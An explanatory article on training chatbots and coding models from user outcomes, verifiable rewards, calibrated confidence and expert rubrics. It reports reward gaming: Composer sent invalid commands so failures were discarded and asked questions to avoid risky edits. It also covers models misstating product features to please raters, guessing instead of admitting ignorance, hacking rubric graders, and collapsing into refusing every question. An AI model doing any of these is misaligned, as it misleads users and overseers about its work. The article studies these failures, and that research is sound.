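The first ratings were almost identical, so a survey at the end of the chat would have missed the large difference in usefulness that showed up in the second ratings. This is good evidence that people can judge a chatbot much better once they know the result, at least when the result is a plain fact about one product.

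However, the study had only ten shopping scenarios. Twenty people took part in each, and the ten people per chatbot all read the same prepared replies. The significance tests compare participants, which makes the evidence look stronger than ten scenarios can support. Participants also didn't spend their own money, and a real buyer might have asked more questions or read a specification.

### Does the honesty last outside the shop?

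Liang and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test mentioned earlier, without further training. Accuracy had fallen after training with immediate feedback but risen after training with hindsight. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect invented material in an answer, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after immediate feedback, no better than guessing. After hindsight training it was 58%, so most of the gap between the two methods on that task came from the harm done by immediate feedback. In dialogue, hindsight training raised accuracy from 58% to 62%.

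*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, looked more closely at how immediate feedback had changed the same models. The study used three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came without information about it. Before training, Llama-3-8B said the product had the feature in 88% of cases when it did, 12% when it didn't and 21% when the information was missing. After training, the figures were 98%, 68% and 85%.

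Before training, a "yes" therefore meant a 73% chance that the shop's information confirmed the feature. Afterwards it meant only a 39% chance, compared with 33% for a customer who asked nothing. The probabilities that the model assigned to the facts hadn't worsened to the same degree, so training seems to have changed what it reported more than what it could work out. That helps explain why hindsight worked so well here. Hindsight can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, but this chatbot usually had the right answer available and only needed an incentive to give it.

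The July version of *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and again reports better results than ordinary RLHF. Both new settings copy the shop's design, in which each item has eight features that are present, absent or unspecified. They show that the result isn't limited to televisions, but they come from the same group and don't test advice whose outcome nobody can look up.

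A related method rewards a chatbot for how the rest of a simulated conversation goes, rather than for what happens after the user acts. In a study with 201 people, *CollabLLM* (2025) reports a 17.6% rise in satisfaction and a 10.4% fall in the time users spent. Both gains are worthwhile, but neither measures whether the answers were right.

### What the product table made easy

After a purchase, the system told the simulated customer the truth about the product. A developer who has a table of these facts could check the chatbot's claims against it without simulating a customer. Simulating the purchase is still useful because it penalises mistakes more heavily when they change what people buy than when they concern features people don't need. But a company that wants a model to give advice on back pain has no table of how each patient will fare. Its simulator would have to predict the result,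 probably from the same books and websites that the chatbot learned from.

According to the researchers' theory, hindsight helps even when the outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world. It reduces the incentive to mislead the rater, but it doesn't make the predictions right. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that two of 40 useless remedies for back pain work. Training would then reward the chatbot for recommending those two, and raters would approve because they would see only the simulated recoveries. With the weaker simulator in the table, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, but that simulator had to simulate purchases from a known list of products, which is much easier than predicting an illness.

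Even a true outcome can leave out something important. One simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight named the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but the customer had no reason to complain because the racks did adjust. The garage customer whose car runs after an unnecessarily large repair has no reason to complain either.

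Customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so partial hindsight would not reveal whether a chatbot had been wrong to tell them that no product was suitable. The researchers also tried *oracle hindsight*, which reveals the features of all three products and would catch both errors. Outside a simulated shop, oracle hindsight means knowing what would have happened if the user had chosen differently.

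### Simulated people are not much like real ones

The researchers call their immediate-feedback method RLHF, but Llama-3.1-70B supplied the training feedback for both methods. The researchers compared the model's choices with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched those of participants 95% of the time. Ten scenarios can't establish much, because a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

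A larger comparison gives more reason to doubt simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people complete 165 tasks with an AI agent and compared these people with 31 language models playing the user. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

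Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, using retail tasks and people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's measured success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company that replaced its raters with simulated ones could therefore lose coverage of some groups without noticing a gap in its data.

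For hindsight training, simulated users also have to believe false claims as readily as people do. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) told language models to play students with a particular misconception and then gave them feedback. The models dropped the misconception and solved the problem from scratch, almost as often when the feedback addressed a different misconception. If a simulated user recognises a false claim too easily, it won't act on it, and training will miss the harm the claim does to people who believe it.

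### Code that programmers keep

Companies can record what real users do instead of simulating them. Code editors are well suited to this because the tool can check whether its suggestion is still in the file, whereas a chatbot has no record of whether a user took the tablets.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, then

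Expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gains from showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases each new version to users and collects data for the next training step within two hours, because reactions to an old version are a poor guide to how the new one should change.

Cursor released a model trained this way on September 12, 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain was mostly fewer interruptions.

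Records of behaviour cover far more interactions than ratings do. Google's developers gave a thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of their assistant's turns, whereas programmers accept or reject every suggestion that Tab shows, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers are also the right judges of what they meant to type next. But they usually accept a suggestion before running the code, so acceptance is weak evidence that the code works.

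The way behaviour is recorded can make this worse. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A suggestion that a programmer spends 15 seconds checking would apparently count as rejected, so training would favour code that people accept at a glance.

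Cursor also trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a retrained version every five hours, after testing it for obvious faults. In a trial with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the code. These are Cursor's own figures, and the measures probably overlap with what the training rewarded.

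Jackson and colleagues prefer real users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. *TellOnce* (2026) offers some support. It compared simulated corrections of a coding agent with 357 real ones from five AI researchers, and the simulation identified the preference behind a correction only about two thirds of the time.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor describes two ways in which Composer gamed its reward. One involved the commands Composer sends to tools to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

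Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking them. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Both tricks relied on cases with no recorded outcome. Suppose a kept edit earns 1 and a deleted edit −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task, attempting it earns −0.4 on average, while avoiding it earns 0. Tab's reward has the same structure but does little harm, because programmers often want no suggestion. A chatbot rated only on advice that people followed would have a similar incentive to give vague answers to hard questions.

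Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to finish their work object to faults that a benchmark would let pass. They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. The two tricks support the first point, since commands failed and edits stopped appearing, but users can object only to faults they notice.

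### Why a kept edit can still be wrong

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 edits are right and 200 are wrong. Programmers delete 10% of the right ones because their plans change, and 40% of the wrong ones because they spot the mistake. They keep 840 edits, of which 720 are right, so knowing that a programmer kept an edit raises the chance that it is right only from 80% to 86%. A deletion is more informative, because half of the deleted edits are wrong.

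Now suppose that after more training, programmers keep 860 edits out of 1,000, a rise of 2.4%, which is close to the rise Cursor reports. Accuracy may have improved from 80% to about 87%. But programmers would also keep 860 if accuracy had stayed at 80% and they now deleted only 30% of the wrong edits because the mistakes had become harder to see. The record of kept code is the same in both cases.

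Records of behaviour miss some failures. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, long before most security holes are found. Beginners may keep all the code because they can't read it well enough to object, and code can stay in a project for years because nobody runs it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, since users will then judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

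A company could follow the code for longer and record whether a later bug fix changed the same lines. It could also have experts check a random sample of the edits that programmers kept. In the example, 91% of the kept edits would be right if accuracy had improved, and 84% if the mistakes had only become harder to see. Checking 400 kept edits would give a margin of error of less than 4 percentage points, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

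## Does training on checkable questions improve answers to uncheckable ones?

Training on questions with known answers often improves a model's reasoning in other subjects, but there is much less evidence that it makes the model more accurate about facts. A model that earns points only for right answers also learns to guess, and it may keep guessing on questions where nobody can catch the mistake. Scoring the model's confidence reduces this problem. Expert-written checklists allow training on questions without a single right answer, but a model can raise its checklist score without giving better answers.

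### Why transfer matters

Suppose a company has verified feedback for a share *c* of its users' questions, and training on that feedback raises accuracy on those questions by *g* percentage points. If a fraction *t* of the gain carries over to all the other questions, then

Overall gain = g × [c + (1 − c)t]

Programming, maths and data analysis make up about 5% of ChatGPT's requests. If training raises accuracy on these requests by 20 points and none of the gain carries over to other questions, overall accuracy rises by 1 point. If a quarter of the gain carries over, overall accuracy rises by 5.75 points, and more than four fifths of that comes from questions that nobody checked. But if training lowers accuracy on the other questions by just over 1 point, the overall gain disappears.

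Measuring *t* for uncheckable questions is hard because researchers need some way to tell whether the answers improved. They usually test the model on a different subject that also has an answer key, or ask a judge which answers it prefers. The first method shows only whether skill carries over between checkable subjects, and the second doesn't measure accuracy.

### Training against an answer key

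Besides unit tests, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checkers for mathematics, such as Lean, and database lookups for facts among the automatic checks behind verifiable rewards. In training, the model often writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

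This method needs no reward model whose mistakes the trained model could exploit, though weak tests and faulty answer keys can still mislead it.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning. Progress has been very fast in mathematics. OpenAI's models solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. One was about Ramsey numbers, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours (Hong, 2026, *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협*). Companies often combine verifiable rewards with other training,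 so these results don't show what verifiable rewards achieve alone.

### From mathematics to other subjects with answer keys

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the language model Qwen3-14B on maths problems only. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers, and another to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on maths and on seven other tests.

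| Test | Before training | Rewarded for right answers | Copied worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Conversational questions | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
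| Detecting invented material | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The rewarded model improved on every test. Its score nearly doubled in maths but rose by only 2.6 points on the healthcare questions. We would expect this difference if the model learned to work through problems in steps, because practising algebra doesn't teach it which drugs interact. Part of the huge gain in planning may come from learning the required answer format, since the untrained model's score of 10.7% suggests that it often failed to use that format.

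Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in maths. This ratio is 29% for the four tests that need little reasoning, but most of that comes from the test of conversational questions, where the score started at only 10%. Without that test, the ratio is under 5%.

Training on worked solutions improved maths almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it seriously harmed performance in other subjects. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern across more than 20 published models. Most of the models that did well in maths failed to transfer their gains to other subjects, and those trained by reinforcement learning transferred them better than those trained on worked solutions.

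Even reinforcement learning doesn't always produce transfer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Rewarding right answers raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. Average accuracy on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and maths, barely changed, going from 53.3% to 53.9%. Hindsight training in the simulated shop did raise scores on TruthfulQA, but those chatbots had mainly learned to report facts they already had.

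### From mathematics to conversation

Studies that compare maths training with chat training usually change both the questions and the reward, so it is unclear which one matters. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 questions from competition maths, several academic subjects, or open-ended chats. The reward came from either an answer check or a reward model that was not given a reference answer.

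The last two columns of the table measure conversation. They give the percentage of contests the model won against a fixed opponent, with another AI model as the judge.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Chat (Arena-Hard) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
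| Several subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 | 61.2 |
| Maths with answer check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 84.8 | 44.4 | 80.3 | 48.8 |

Training on checked maths produced 71% of chat training's improvement on Arena-Hard and 45% of its improvement on AlpacaEval. More checkable questions probably wouldn't close the gap, since an existing model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions from several subjects, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

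These gains probably overstate what a company would see with a finished chatbot. The experiment started from a base model, which has had little or no training as an assistant, so some of the improvement in chat may come from learning to give a complete reply. A similar effect is less likely to explain the maths gains, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare from the start.

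The chat scores also measure an AI judge's preferences, which may have little to do with whether the answers were right. When a second judge, Google's Gemini, scored the answers, chat training still came out ahead, but its lead on Arena-Hard was roughly half as large. Training with an answer check did not improve scores on the science questions, which have an answer key, and the version trained on several subjects scored 4.5 points lower than the untrained model. That test has only 198 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

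Transfer in the other direction was stronger than we might expect. Training on chats with a reward model improved maths almost as much as training with checked answers did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model already captures something about correctness. Alternatively, both kinds of training may mostly bring out abilities that the model being trained already had. The maths result agrees with the repaired version of the reading experiment, in which training on Chatbot Arena votes raised accuracy by 23 points.

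The two methods can be combined. Training on checked maths first and then on chats gave the best maths score in the table and matched training on chats alone on Arena-Hard, but it scored lower on AlpacaEval.

### Easy questions and weak supervisors

Earlier experiments asked whether training can reach beyond what the supervisor is able to judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used a small model as a stand-in for a human who can't fully check a stronger one. The small model labelled the training examples, mistakes included, and a larger model learned from those labels. They measured success as

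Share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and a student model would reach 90% when trained on correct labels, a student that reaches 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Training it to favor its own confident answers over the labels raised this to almost 80%. It recovered much less when trained to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is what a reward model does.

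Two studies from 2024 used correct labels, but only for easy questions. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions usually recovered 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard ones would have given. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on easier competition maths problems, and using it to score solutions to harder ones also improved results.

These experiments were encouraging for companies whose experts can check only simple cases. But the experiments tested models on harder questions of the same kind, such as long equations after training on short ones. The later studies by Huan, Damani and Yin tested models on different subjects from those they were trained on, and got much less consistent results. A company that can verify simple questions about drug doses should therefore expect training on them to help more with difficult questions about doses than with questions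 about immigration law.

### The reward for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that the usual scoring encourages such guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing raises the expected score even when the guess has only a tiny chance of being right.

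Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits what it doesn't know, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it scores about 64% and gives about 360 wrong answers. A developer who looks only at the score will prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that a few extra tests for invented answers will help, and want the main benchmarks to stop penalising models that admit uncertainty.

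Guessing does little harm in a maths exercise, where the checker marks the wrong answer, but it does more when someone asks about a medicine and can't tell a guess from knowledge. If a habit of guessing carries over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, a company could make its model less trustworthy on the questions for which it has no feedback.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that training on checkable questions can make models less likely to decline questions that have no answer. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave them unanswerable questions, to which the models could reply "I don't know." Some were maths problems with a crucial fact missing, such as one that asked how many words a speech should have without saying how long it must last. Others were factual, such as "where are all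 aliens located?" On one set of the maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. On the factual questions, the four trained models declined between 1% and 16% of the time.

Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding the model for declining them, largely solved the problem for three of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable maths problems and 99% of the factual ones. Accuracy on primary-school maths fell modestly, from 90% to 85%. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training problems.

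The 99% is less impressive than it looks because Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in maths. A model that had started to decline nearly every factual question would have scored just as well. Some of the training problems were also faulty. An AI model had written them by altering solvable problems, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of the alterations had failed.

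### Scoring confidence

A simple remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, much as Cursor's reward for Tab does for rejected suggestions. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *λ* and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

*TIAR* (2026) points out that with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A company could choose a high threshold for medical questions and a low one for film recommendations.

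In practice, such penalties can train a model to refuse every question. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong, so a group of its answers often contains only mistakes and refusals. The refusals score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely. Once the model refuses every time, all its answers score the same and it stops learning. *TIAR* tries to avoid this by setting the reward for refusing at 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. The reward is then 1 on a question the model never gets right and −1 on a question it always gets right.

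Damani and colleagues instead asked the model to give both an answer and its confidence *q*, between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, but the same answer given with 10% confidence earns only −0.01. The model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right, and its expected reward is then *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model has no reason to give an answer it knows to be wrong just to be sure about its failure.

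They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The table's first two columns are for HotpotQA, and the last two are averages over the six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
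| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Scoring the model's confidence during training barely reduced its accuracy and brought its stated confidence much closer to how often it was right. Some of this improvement carried over to other questions, where ordinary training had made the model's confidence less reliable than before. This is useful for answers that nobody can check, because a user who sees that the model is only 40% sure can look elsewhere. But a calibration error of 0.21 is still large. A model with that error might be right 56% of the time and claim to be 77% sure on average.

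The formula also gives the model little incentive to improve on very hard questions, because raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. This may be one reason *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) recommends giving correctness more weight than confidence. The paper also presents the tendency to give up as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' case for penalising errors.

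*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold it is given, so a company doesn't need a separate model for each threshold. It reports that the method largely preserves the model's other abilities. Like most of this research, it tests the method mainly on questions with known answers, where researchers can check whether the stated confidence was justified.

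### Checklists written by experts

Many questions have no single right answer but still have features that a good answer should include. A *rubric* lists these features and gives each one a weight. A typical score is

Score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is the criterion's weight. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a toddler's fever. A paediatrician might give 5 points for a dose that suits the child's weight, 3 for listing the symptoms that require a doctor, and 2 for plain language. An answer that gets the dose right in plain language but omits the symptoms scores 0.7. An AI model usually does the grading, so the expert writes the list once and the company can apply it to thousands of answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion.

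*Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites strong reported gains from this approach, but in its own experiments the rubric scores became misleading late in training, when they diverged from an independent measure of quality. A company that tracked the independent measure could therefore have stopped training in time. Part of the problem is that criteria work best when they are specific to one question, but these are hard to write for a large dataset, so developers fall back on generic templates that a model can satisfy with stock phrases.

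*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the training-data company Scale AI, studies how models earn undeserved points on medical and scientific questions. With a weak AI grader, scores rose sharply in training, but a panel of three stronger graders didn't confirm the gains. The weak grader often accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion, or gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the fever example, it might accept "see a doctor if you are worried" as a list of dangerous symptoms.

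A stronger grader made fewer of these mistakes but could not make up for gaps in the rubric. The paediatrician's rubric, for instance, deducts no points for a false statement elsewhere in the answer. Graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Those judges were AI models too and may have had their own biases, so the disagreement doesn't prove that training made the answers worse. But it is a good reason not to treat a rising rubric score as evidence of better advice.

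*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) suggests protections such as letting a program check every criterion it can and showing the AI grader only the material it needs for the rest. A program could compare the toddler's dose with a table. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. This makes the model's choice easy to check, but someone still has to decide which option is right, and recognising a good answer is a different skill from writing one.

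### Is a solved problem enough?

In mathematics, where answers are easiest to verify, some leading researchers doubt that correct answers should be the goal. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by September 16.

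The medallists argue that a solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Mathematicians would discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. If companies announce solutions faster than people can absorb them, people no longer gain this understanding from them. The medallists also complain about rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work. The Navier–Stokes result had already caused such a dispute. According to Hong, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and a colleague had developed over several months, while OpenAI denied having access to his work.

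In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a great deal from working on problems, including those they fail to solve. As a boy, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials. But he objects to ranking understanding above solutions for everyone. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means, and he thinks having both kinds of mathematician has been good for the subject. OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him.

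Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a stronger defence of solutions by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen argues that a true theorem can be useful even if nobody fully understands its proof, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. His employer benefits from this view, but his point about existing practice is fair. An engineer who needs to know that an equation always has a solution may have little need to know why. In the same article, the mathematician Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but says that universities, which have long rewarded researchers for publishing results, should reconsider their own incentives too.

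A proof checker can't reward an AI model for how much a proof teaches people. Mathematicians could rate how much they learned from each proof, but a clear style can make readers feel that they understand more than they do. A better test would be to give each student one of two proofs to study and see which group does better on a new problem.
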